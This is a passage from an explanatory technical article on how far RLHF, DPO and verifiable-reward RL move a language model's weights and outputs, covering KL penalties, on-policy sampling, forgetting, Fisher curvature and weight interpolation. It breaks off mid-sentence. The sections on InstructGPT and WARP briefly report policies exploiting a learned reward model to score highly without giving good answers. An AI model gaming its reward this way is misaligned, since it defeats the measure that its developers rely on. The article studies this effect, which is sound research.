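# How far RLHF and KL-regularized reinforcement learning move a model's weights, and whether this explains smooth interpolation

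## The starting checkpoint, the update and the ways to measure the distance between them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the last stages in training a large language model. The model writes answers, a reward function grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This can greatly change the model's behaviour, for instance by making it much better at mathematics, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, shift by roughly a thousandth of their overall size. Researchers can also blend the models from before and after RL by averaging their weights, and the blend often works and behaves somewhere in between. Whether blending works because the change was small depends on what "small" means. The literature uses the word in at least five senses, and a change can be small in one sense and large in another.

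### Weights, policies and the stages of training

A model's weights are the numbers stored inside it, most of them in rectangular tables called weight matrices. A layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix and passes the result on. GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2020, has matrices with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are answers to a prompt.

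Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a recent open example from the Allen Institute for AI, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a shorter run on long documents. The result is called the pretrained or base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains this model to reproduce fixed example answers.

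Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard method. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, which produced the SFT model. Labelers then ranked sets of four to nine model answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model that gives any answer a single score. Finally, it ran RL against that score, subtracting a penalty when the policy's token probabilities drifted from those of the SFT model. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimization, in which a policy finds answers that score highly without being good.

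*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or an RL loop. DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities that the SFT model gives them. DPO is not strictly RL, but papers on weight changes often count it as RL.

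A third option is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. Tülu 3 and the main Olmo 3 models went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and apply RLVR directly to the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with SFT on some conversational examples, followed by RL, another round of SFT and a second round of RL.

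### The starting checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The starting checkpoint is the one from which an RL or preference-tuning stage begins. A model with two RL stages, like DeepSeek-R1, has two starting checkpoints.

Claims that RL leaves a model "close to base" usually refer to the starting checkpoint, not the pretrained model. Even careful papers use "base" for models that have had further training. Rafailov and colleagues call the SFT model the "base reference policy". *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "Base" in one comparison for a model that DeepSeek had already trained on a stronger model's answers. That training had moved the model's weights by about 12% of their norm, or overall size.

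*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) shows how much the choice of starting checkpoint matters. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models, SFT moved the weights by 15–16% of their norm, DPO then moved them by 0.04–0.09%, and RLVR by 0.08–0.11%. The later stages moved the weights far too little to reverse the SFT change, so the finished Instruct model is still about 16% away from the pretrained model. Only the RL-Zero models are literally "close to base", because they start from the base model and end 0.06–0.15% away from it.

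The starting checkpoint is also distinct from the reference policy, or anchor, which is the model the penalty pulls the trained model toward. The two are the same in InstructGPT, but they can differ, and some training runs have no anchor. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the RL stage of Olmo 3 used no such penalty. The weights still moved by only about a thousandth in that stage, which is an early hint that the penalty doesn't explain why weight changes are small.

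### The update, and the line between two models

The update is the final weights minus the starting checkpoint's weights. Other names for it are delta and task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the latter for the difference between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained original, and later authors use it for any starting point. Once the update exists as an object, one can scale it and add it back:

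interpolated weights = start + η × update

Setting η (eta) to 0 gives the starting checkpoint, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained model. If RL moved a weight from 0.0200 to 0.0204, η = 0.3 gives 0.02012. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) writes the same interpolation as (1 − η) × start + η × final.

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so applying half the update need not produce half the change in the answers, or even sensible answers. Experiments show that models along the line between the two sets of weights often do behave predictably, and that subtracting an update can have the opposite effect to adding it. Ilharco and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting update from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little damage to the model's ability to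 predict ordinary text. A random change of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8%.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far apart two policies are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights.

Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives each 50%, and the trained model gives A 90% and B 10%. Then

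KL(new ‖ old) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

in units called nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric: with the two models swapped, it comes to 0.51. The penalty in RLHF uses the direction shown here, trained model first, and that choice has consequences. Raising an answer from one in a million to one half costs about 6.2 nats. Dropping an answer from one half to one in a million costs only 0.7. So a policy pays heavily for giving answers that the reference would almost never give, and rather little for ceasing to give some that it would.

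The divergence adds up over the tokens in an answer. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, so per-token and per-answer figures are not directly comparable.

Shiromani explains that, along the interpolation line, KL divergence grows with the square of the step close to the starting checkpoint, so halving a small η cuts the divergence to about a quarter. In the two-answer example, suppose that half the update produces half the shift in log-odds. The blend then gives A 75%, which keeps 25 of the 40 percentage points gained, at a divergence of 0.13, roughly a third of the full 0.37. If A is the answer that earns the reward, this is one reason to interpolate, but it depends on the assumption about log-odds.

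### Five senses of "small"

KL divergence measures smallness in what the model does. The remaining four measures look at the weights.

The simplest measure is the norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of the starting weights. Shiromani's percentages above are ratios of this kind.

One can also count how many weights changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL leaves most weights effectively untouched. They define update sparsity as the share of weights unchanged by training, and count a weight as unchanged if its values before and after differ by at most 0.00001. Their models are in the 16-bit format bf16, which is coarse enough to round small changes away.

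A matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, and it maps each to an output direction, scaled by a factor called a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A rank-one update therefore acts on a single input direction and maps everything perpendicular to it to zero. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method of the same name that freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update. The inner dimension of that product can be as low as one or two, so the update has low rank by construction.

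Exact rank is a crude measure, because a singular value of one billionth counts as much as one of ten. Researchers therefore also report an effective rank. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) computes it by rescaling the singular values to sum to one and taking the exponential of their entropy. Singular values of 1 and 0.001 give an exact rank of 2 and an effective rank of about 1.01. Multiplying the whole update by a thousand changes neither number, because both describe the update's shape rather than its size.

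The fifth sense is how much training changes the spectrum, the full list of the weight matrix's singular values. Yu and colleagues measure this by taking the norm of the difference between the lists before and after training and dividing it by the norm of the original list.

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to separate these measures. Take the one with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose singular values are 2 and 1, and change it in five ways:

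| Change | Norm of the update, relative to the matrix | Entries changed | Rank of the update | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to both diagonal entries | 0.06% | 2 of 4 | 2 | 2.001 and 1.001 |
| Add 5 to every entry | 447% | 4 of 4 | 1 | 11.5 and 1.5 |
| Add 0.001 to the top-right entry | 0.04% | 1 of 4 | 1 | 2.000 and 1.000 |
| Add 1,000 to the top-right entry | about 45,000% | 1 of 4 | 1 | 1,000 and 0.002 |
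| Reverse the sign of every entry | 200% | 2 of 4 | 2 | 2 and 1 |

The rank and sparsity of an update don't measure its size, and comparing the spectra of two matrices can miss a large change. Adding 0.001 to each diagonal entry of a weight matrix barely changes it, yet the update has full rank. Adding 5 to every entry has rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero change, but is far larger than the original weights. An update to a single entry is equally sparse whether it adds 0.001 or 1,000. Reversing the sign of every entry negates the matrix's outputs but leaves its singular values unchanged.

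An update that changes few weights can still have high rank, and this is even more pronounced in matrices of realistic size. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, changing every diagonal entry alters about 0.02% of the entries, but the update has rank 4,096. Scattered changes behave similarly. *GeoRA* (2026) compared sparse random noise with dense random noise and found their spectra nearly indistinguishable.

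The singular values of a matrix cannot move further than the norm of the update, so a small norm guarantees a small change in them. But updates with similar norms can change the singular values by very different amounts. Two of the models in Yu and colleagues' comparison started from the same checkpoint. An RL run called JustRL moved the weights by 0.50% of their norm, and a comparable SFT run moved them by 0.72%. Yet the typical change in singular values was about fourteen times larger in the RL run, at 0.20% against 0.014%.

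Weights and behaviour are even more loosely related, because the size of a weight change does not by itself determine its effect. Reordering the hidden units inside a layer, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes many weights by a large amount but leaves the policy exactly the same, with a KL divergence of zero. Conversely, one small change to GPT-2's weights strongly affected its toxicity, while a random change of equal length had no effect on it.

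Saying that RL makes "small" changes therefore does not yet explain why methods such as WARP, which interpolates back toward the starting weights, produce policies whose reward and KL divergence vary gradually with η. It is still unclear which of these senses of "small", if any, makes interpolated policies behave smoothly.

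## How reinforcement learning keeps a model's outputs near its starting point

RLHF limits KL divergence directly with a penalty. Many recent RL runs drop the penalty, and some of the resulting models still end close to where they began. The main reason seems to be that RL trains a model on its own answers, which favours solutions it was already fairly likely to produce. This effect is weaker than the theory behind it suggests, and it fails when the reward comes from a learned model that the policy can exploit.

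### The KL penalty and its optimum

For a single prompt, the standard objective is

J(π) = average reward of π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average weights the reward r(y) of each answer y by π(y), the probability that the policy gives that answer.

If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would follow a simple formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Write both terms as sums over answers and collect them under one logarithm:

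J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × ln[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The expression under the fraction bar would be a policy if its values summed to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. The same equation implies that any other policy falls short of the best score by an amount proportional to its KL divergence from π*, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows.

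The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their relative odds, and an answer that has zero probability under the reference still has zero probability afterward.

Suppose the reference policy gives three possible answers to a prompt probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while the other two are correct and earn 1. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the correct answers' probabilities by e, so the three values become 0.7, 0.54 and 0.27. Dividing by their sum, 1.52, gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The chance of a correct answer rises from 30% to 54%, at a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats. At β = 0.1, the chance is 99.99% and the divergence is 1.20 nats. In both cases, the second answer remains twice as likely as the third.

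How strictly a given β constrains the model depends on the scale of the reward. When one answer's reward exceeds another's by exactly β, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e, or about 2.7. A reward lead of 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

Dymetman shows that when the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the optimum approaches the "filtered model" as β shrinks toward zero. This is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. In the example, its probabilities are 0, 2/3 and 1/3. When β is exactly zero, every policy that is always correct gets the same score, so the objective doesn't favour the filtered model over a policy that gives the third answer every time.

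### On-policy sampling as an implicit constraint

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that RL moves a model toward the filtered model even without a penalty, because it is on-policy, meaning that it learns from the current model's own answers. Policy gradient methods, the family of RL algorithms that most language model training uses, can reinforce only answers that the model produces, whereas SFT can teach it answers it would never produce because they come from another source.

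The argument rests on a lemma about rejection sampling. Draw answers from a policy p and throw away the wrong ones. Of all the policies that are always correct, the one that results has the smallest KL divergence from p. To see why, let s be the probability that p gives a correct answer. For any policy q that is always correct,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ filtered p) − ln s

The last term is fixed, and the other is zero only if q is the filtered version of p. In the example s is 0.3, so the nearest always-correct policy is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats away. SFT on the third answer alone would also produce an always-correct policy, but one 2.30 nats away.

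Shenfeld and colleagues then treat each policy gradient update as two steps: filter the current policy down to its correct answers, then fit the model to the result. They prove that repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The theorem assumes a binary reward and a convex family of possible policies. The detailed proof is stricter, requiring an exponential family (a mathematically convenient class) that contains at least one always-correct policy, and fits that are exact or very nearly so.

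Language models don't meet these conditions. The authors acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family, and that this may prevent exact convergence. A language model also gives every answer a nonzero probability, so it can approach perfect correctness but never reach it.

The exact fit also matters, because one gradient step does not complete it. Suppose each answer in the three-answer example has its own adjustable score, a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The gradient raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the second answer's score rises faster than the third's. By the time the policy is 98% correct, the odds between those two answers have gone from 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

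| Policy | Answer 1 (wrong) | Answer 2 (correct) | Answer 3 (correct) | KL from the start, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Optimum with a penalty, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Nearest always-correct policy | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Policy gradient without a penalty, at 98% correct | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| SFT on answer 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
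| SFT on answer 3 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The policy gradient run's divergence is slightly above 1.09, the smallest possible at 98% correct. With more training, the model would drift toward giving only the second answer. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss of variety in a small transformer that learned to find paths through a graph. Without a KL term, its answers kept getting less diverse even after it solved every training problem.

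Dymetman describes another way to reach the same outcome. Suppose the network can only approximate the filtered model. One candidate is 93% correct and keeps the filtered model's mix of three correct answers. Another is 98% correct but gives a single answer 88% of the time. When β is small enough, the second scores higher on the objective.

So the claim that RL finds the *closest* correct policy is an idealization. But on-policy training does favour correct answers that the model already gives fairly often, and moving toward those answers adds little KL divergence. Even a complete collapse onto the second answer would produce a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, well below the 2.30 nats from SFT on the third.

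### KL divergence and forgetting

To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on three tasks: maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. They compared SFT with RL across dozens of runs with different settings. For RL on the language model, they used GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the others. For the robot-control model, they used REINFORCE, an older and simpler method. All the RL runs had binary rewards and no KL penalty.

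To measure how much each model forgot, the experiments tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to their new task, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge and coding, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. RL raised performance on the new task while leaving the old skills almost intact. SFT also raised performance on the new task but weakened the old skills, most severely in maths.

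RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain why it keeps a model's outputs closer to their starting point: it trains on the model's own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. An experiment on the chemistry questions tested these features separately by comparing four training objectives. GRPO has both features and SFT has neither. A simplified version of REINFORCE trained only on the model's own correct answers, while SimPO used correct and incorrect answers from outside sources. REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO like SFT, so the difference came from the source of the answers.

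Shenfeld and colleagues also propose an "empirical forgetting law", in which the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the *new* task, predicts how much the model forgets. Testing this took hundreds of runs, so they used a small network trained to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, and measured forgetting as lost accuracy on the clothing. RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, with an R² of 0.96. In the language models, R² was 0.71. Several measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less accurately.

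In one version of the toy experiment, the authors worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting policy, then used SFT to train it on those labels. That network forgot even less than the networks trained with RL. RL therefore seems to reduce forgetting only through the policy it ends up with.

The law and the theorem use KL divergence in opposite directions. The best predictor of forgetting was forward KL, KL(start ‖ trained), whereas the theorem is about minimizing reverse KL, KL(trained ‖ start). Forward KL is large when the trained model stops giving answers that the starting model gave, which is close to what forgetting means. The direction made little difference in practice, since reverse KL also reached an R² of 0.93.

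### Disputes over the forgetting law

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that on-policy data reduces forgetting, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SFT gained 11 points but lost an average of 38 on other tasks. GRPO gained 15 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

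They disagree about the law itself, reporting that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. One of their results also seems to conflict with the rejection-sampling lemma. They sampled answers from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them with SFT. By the lemma, those answers come from the nearest always-correct policy, so the model should have forgotten little, but it forgot much more than the RL models did. Collecting new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of this forgetting. A plausible reason is that repeated training on a fixed sample teaches a model those particular answers rather than the distribution they came from. If so, a model can be trained on answers from the nearest always-correct policy and still not end up near that policy.

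Later theory doesn't resolve the dispute. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, takes the forgetting law as an assumption and derives consequences from it.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in a row. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59% just after training on each task to 48% after all five. With SFT, it fell from 63% to 40%. RL caused less forgetting than SFT, but still a good deal. Adding a KL penalty raised GRPO's final accuracy to 52% in this model, though the gain was not consistent across the three model sizes they tried.

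Luo and colleagues blame the choice of prompts. The penalty measures divergence on the task the model is currently learning, while forgetting happens on earlier tasks, where the model's answers can drift unchecked. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

(range of the reward) × √(H/2 × average KL per token on the old task)

where H is the maximum answer length in tokens. The bound identifies the right quantity to watch, but it is very loose. For 500-token answers and an average of 0.01 nats per token, it allows a loss of 1.58 times the full range of the reward, which rules out nothing.

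The paper also says that RL's Razor partly attributes reduced forgetting to the KL penalty. This is a misreading, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. The point about prompts still holds. KL divergence is measured on a particular set of prompts, so a model that has barely changed on maths problems may have changed more elsewhere.

### Most token choices barely change

A KL divergence for whole answers doesn't show where in the answer the change occurs. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR, using the trained models' answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition. At each token, they measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69.

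A model trained with the SimpleRL recipe showed almost no change at more than 98% of token positions. For DAPO, a less restrictive recipe with no KL penalty, the figure was above 83%. SFT changed many more positions. Where RL made a clear difference, it mostly reranked tokens that were already likely under the original model. At those positions, the DAPO model's top choice was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time, and the SimpleRL model's top choice was among them more than 90% of the time.

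These few changes accounted for most of the improvement. The original model solved about 8% of the problems. When *Sparse but Critical* replaced an average of 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, with tokens from the SimpleRL model, accuracy rose above 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. Replacing 29 tokens in the SimpleRL model's answers with tokens from the original model brought accuracy back to about 8%. DAPO's larger gains required more swaps. Replacing about 280 tokens per answer, or 8% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 44%.

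Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps. This suggests that useful intermediate behaviour exists between the two models, although swapping tokens differs from averaging weights.

KL divergence adds up over the tokens in an answer, so two policies that agree on almost every token can still be many nats apart if they differ on a couple of hundred.

### Why a learned reward still needs a penalty

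The work on WARP provides the clearest evidence that on-policy sampling is not always enough to keep a model's outputs near its starting point. Ramé and colleagues trained Google's open model Gemma 7B as a conversational assistant. They used REINFORCE on the model's own answers, with a learned reward model, and varied β while keeping the SFT model as a fixed anchor. They trained for up to 9,000 steps but stopped any run whose KL divergence reached 200.

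With β = 0, that took only about 1,000 steps. The reward rose sharply, largely because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. The reward quickly stalled at around −0.62 with β = 0.1, and levelled off at around −0.46 with β = 0.01.

A divergence of 200 nats is very large. For a 500-token answer, it would average 0.4 nats per token, and a typical answer from the trained policy would be roughly 10^87 times as likely under that policy as under the SFT model. A binary reward does not require such a large move. By the rejection-sampling lemma, a policy can become always correct with a divergence of −ln s, where s is the starting model's success rate. This is only 6.9 nats even if the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand tries.

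The kind of reward probably explains this. A binary reward scores all correct answers equally, so a policy that gives only correct answers cannot increase its reward further. A reward model gives graded scores, so one answer nearly always scores slightly higher than the rest. Dymetman notes that when a single answer has the highest reward, the best policy without a penalty gives that answer every time. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same collapse in image generators as β approaches zero.

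A small change to the three-answer example produces it. If the third answer's reward is raised from 1 to 1.2 and β is set to 0.05, the optimal policy gives the third answer 96% of the time, compared with 33% when the rewards are equal. As β shrinks further, the optimal policy approaches the one that SFT on the third answer would produce, which is 2.30 nats from the starting policy. If the top-scoring answer had a starting probability of one in a billion, that distance would be 20.7 nats.

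On-policy sampling does little to prevent this, because it keeps each update close to the *current* policy, which changes during training. An answer that was almost impossible at the start can become likely through many small steps, as long as the answers along the way score progressively better. The reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy moves. Ramé and colleagues say that theirs reflects human preferences accurately only at low KL, so answers that the SFT model would almost never give are a likely place to find undeserved high scores.

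This explanation is an inference, because the Gemma and Qwen experiments also differed in model size, algorithm and length of training, and neither paper changed the type of reward while holding everything else fixed.

A penalty can also help on tasks with checkable answers, by keeping the model's answers varied. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to write database queries. Without a penalty, the variety of its answers collapsed within about 40 steps, and accuracy then stopped improving. A model can collapse this way without moving far from its starting point, because settling on an answer that was already common adds little KL divergence. But RL then has few alternative answers to learn from.

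In *PrAg-PO* (2026), strengthening the penalty by raising β delayed the collapse of GRPO training on maths but substantially reduced accuracy. *ReToolSQL* avoided this loss by lowering β from 0.005 to 0.001 at step 40 and removing the penalty at step 80. Answers stayed varied and accuracy kept rising. WARP instead relaxes the constraint by letting the anchor follow the policy.

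## How far the weights move, and what that distance predicts

A policy's KL divergence from its starting point depends on the direction of the weight update as well as its length, so a long update can produce much less KL divergence than a short one. RL updates tend to be short, often about a thousandth of the weights' norm, and small learning rates explain much of this. But an update's length is a poor predictor of what the model has forgotten.

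### From KL divergence to distance

For small updates, a standard approximation links KL divergence to the change in the weights. Suppose that an update Δ changes the probability of answer y from p(y) to p(y) × (1 + ε(y)). Then

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p(y) × (1 + ε(y)) × ln(1 + ε(y)) ≈ Σ p(y) × ε(y) + ½ Σ p(y) × ε(y)²

The first sum on the right is zero, because the probabilities sum to one both before and after the update. To a first approximation, ε(y) equals g(y)·Δ, where g(y) is the gradient of ln p(y), a list of how fast the log-probability rises with each weight. Substituting this gives

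KL(new ‖ old) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F = Σ p(y) g(y) g(y)ᵀ

F is the Fisher information, a matrix with one row and one column for each weight. Dividing ΔᵀFΔ by the squared length of Δ gives the curvature in the direction of Δ, which measures how quickly KL grows as the weights move that way.

For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, and choose between two answers. The log-odds of the first answer are a + b, and both weights start at zero, so every entry of F is 0.25. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005 nats. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount, whether 0.1 or 100, leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero.

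Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use the approximation to argue that an RL step can't move the weights far. They start by limiting the step's KL divergence. Suppose the step fits the model to a target, namely the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β). For small steps, the new policy's divergence from the old one is then at most about the target's divergence from the old one. Call this limit K. If the curvature is at least μ in every direction that the update uses (a condition they write as F ≥ μI), then

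½ μ‖Δ‖² ≤ ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ K, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

up to an error that vanishes for small steps. In the two-weight model, the curvature is 0.5 when both weights rise together. A limit of 0.005 nats then allows a move of at most 0.14, which is exactly the length of the update that raised both by 0.1. When one weight rises and the other falls, μ is zero and the formula sets no limit at all.

### Flat directions

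Large networks also have directions with zero curvature. A transformer's attention layers contain several heads, which gather information from other tokens in parallel. Each head multiplies its inputs by a value matrix, and an output matrix later maps the result back. Rotating the space between these two matrices changes the weights in both but leaves the layer's output exactly the same. A head with 128 internal dimensions has 8,128 independent rotations, and F is zero along all of them. Swapping two heads also leaves the policy unchanged, though it can move the weights far. Zhu and colleagues use both rotations and swaps in one experiment to rearrange a layer without changing what it computes.

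Their proposition avoids such cases by requiring a minimum curvature only in the directions that the update uses. This assumption is natural for plain gradient descent, because the gradient has no component along an exactly flat direction. But most language model training uses Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately and can therefore give a step a component along a flat direction. Zhu and colleagues don't measure μ, because measuring curvature over long reasoning answers would take too much computation. Without a value for μ, the bound doesn't give a numerical distance.

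Shiromani measured the curvature along the updates by computing ½ ΔᵀFΔ on about 51,000 tokens of web, chat, mathematics and code text. Dividing this by the average for random weight changes of the same length from the same checkpoint gives a ratio Shiromani calls leverage. Leverage was 5.4–5.7 for the SFT stages of Olmo 3 and 388–1,508 for RL with verifiable rewards across several models. For DPO, it ranged from 378 in Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight chat model, to 22,570 in Tülu 3.

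In Qwen2.5-0.5B, moving the weights in a random direction by 0.1% of their norm shifts the model's outputs by about 0.0001 nats per token. By the same approximation, a GRPO update of that length shifts them by 0.02–0.03 nats per token. So although RL updates are short, they point in directions to which the model's outputs are unusually sensitive. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Zhu and colleagues that RL favours low-curvature directions, although they used a proxy for curvature instead of measuring it.

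KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so an update with 100 times the leverage (KL per unit of squared distance) reaches the same divergence at a tenth of the distance. The KL divergence alone therefore doesn't determine how far the weights have moved, even roughly.

The quadratic approximation also has a limited range. Shiromani tested it at several points along the line from the starting checkpoint to the trained model. For 10 of 12 released DPO and RL updates, it roughly held all the way to the trained model. For the two Olmo 3 SFT updates, it held only over the first 3–10% of the line, depending on the text.

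### Many small steps

The bound on distance covers one training step, measured from the policy just before it, and steps can add up. Under the quadratic approximation, 1,000 equal steps in the same direction produce a million times as much KL as a single step. If a single step produces 0.0002 nats, the total is 200 nats, the divergence at which the unpenalized run in the WARP experiments was stopped.

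For runs without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues derive the limit K from clipping, which algorithms such as GRPO and DAPO use to remove the incentive to change a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set range. They assume in their lemma that every ratio stays inside the range, but clipping doesn't force ratios back. The general form of the lemma is also loose. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2 and 500-token answers, it allows up to 112 nats in a single step, though the limit tightens to the order of the squared clipping range when steps are small.

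Zhu and colleagues also tracked KL divergence during a DAPO run without a KL penalty, and it rose steadily throughout training. They present this gradual rise as evidence that the policy is constrained. But a limit on each step still allows the divergence to keep growing, and their argument doesn't establish a limit on the total.

### The optimizer's limit

Adam sets a more direct limit on how far the weights move. For each weight, it divides a running average of recent gradients by a running measure of their size, so doubling every gradient leaves the step unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky note in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) that a step is usually close to the learning rate in size, and prove that it cannot exceed ten times the learning rate under the default settings.

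Zhu and colleagues train with a learning rate of 0.000001. If every step had the same sign, a weight would move by about 0.009 over 9,000 steps, the length of the longest WARP runs. If the signs were random, most of the steps would cancel, and the weight would typically move by √9,000 × 0.000001, or about 0.0001. A typical weight of 0.02 would therefore change by 45% if the signs all matched and by 0.5% if they were random.

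This calculation uses neither the reward nor the KL penalty. It helps explain why the RL stage of Olmo 3, which had no KL penalty, still moved the weights by only about a thousandth.

Miahi and Belilovsky report that RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT because it is sensitive to large policy changes. A common choice is 0.000003, and their GRPO runs became unstable above about 0.000005. This may be partly because RL updates point in directions where a small change in the weights changes the outputs a lot, so only small steps are safe. In that case, the need to limit policy changes still determines how far the weights move, but through the choice of learning rate.

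### Measured distances

The gap between SFT and later stages is large in most released models. The following figures from Shiromani give the norm of each stage's update as a percentage of the norm of the weights at its starting checkpoint:

| Model | SFT | DPO | RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 15–16% | 0.04–0.09% | 0.06–0.15% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2.6% | 0.084% | 0.071% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9% | – | 0.033% |
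| OLMo 2 1B | – | 0.085% | 0.053% |
| Zephyr 7B | – | 0.14% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its successors | 12% | – | 0.081% (DeepScaleR), 0.32% (ProRL) |

Within a model family, SFT moved the weights roughly 30 to 400 times as far as the later stages did. *Sparse but Critical* also finds that SFT changed the weights more than RL did, using a different measure, the sum of all absolute weight changes divided by the summed sizes of the old and new weights. This ratio was 0.003 in one Qwen model and 0.009 in another after SFT, and substantially lower in both after RL.

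None of these rows isolates RLHF with a learned reward, the kind of training WARP uses. The Qwen2.5 instruct models went through both SFT and RLHF, and in the four sizes Shiromani measured, their weights ended 1.0–4.2% from the base models' weights. Those totals don't show how much of the distance came from RLHF.

The released models also differ in learning rate, data and length of training, so the table doesn't show that RL is inherently a short-distance method. Shiromani compared the methods more directly by training Qwen2.5-0.5B at several fixed learning rates:

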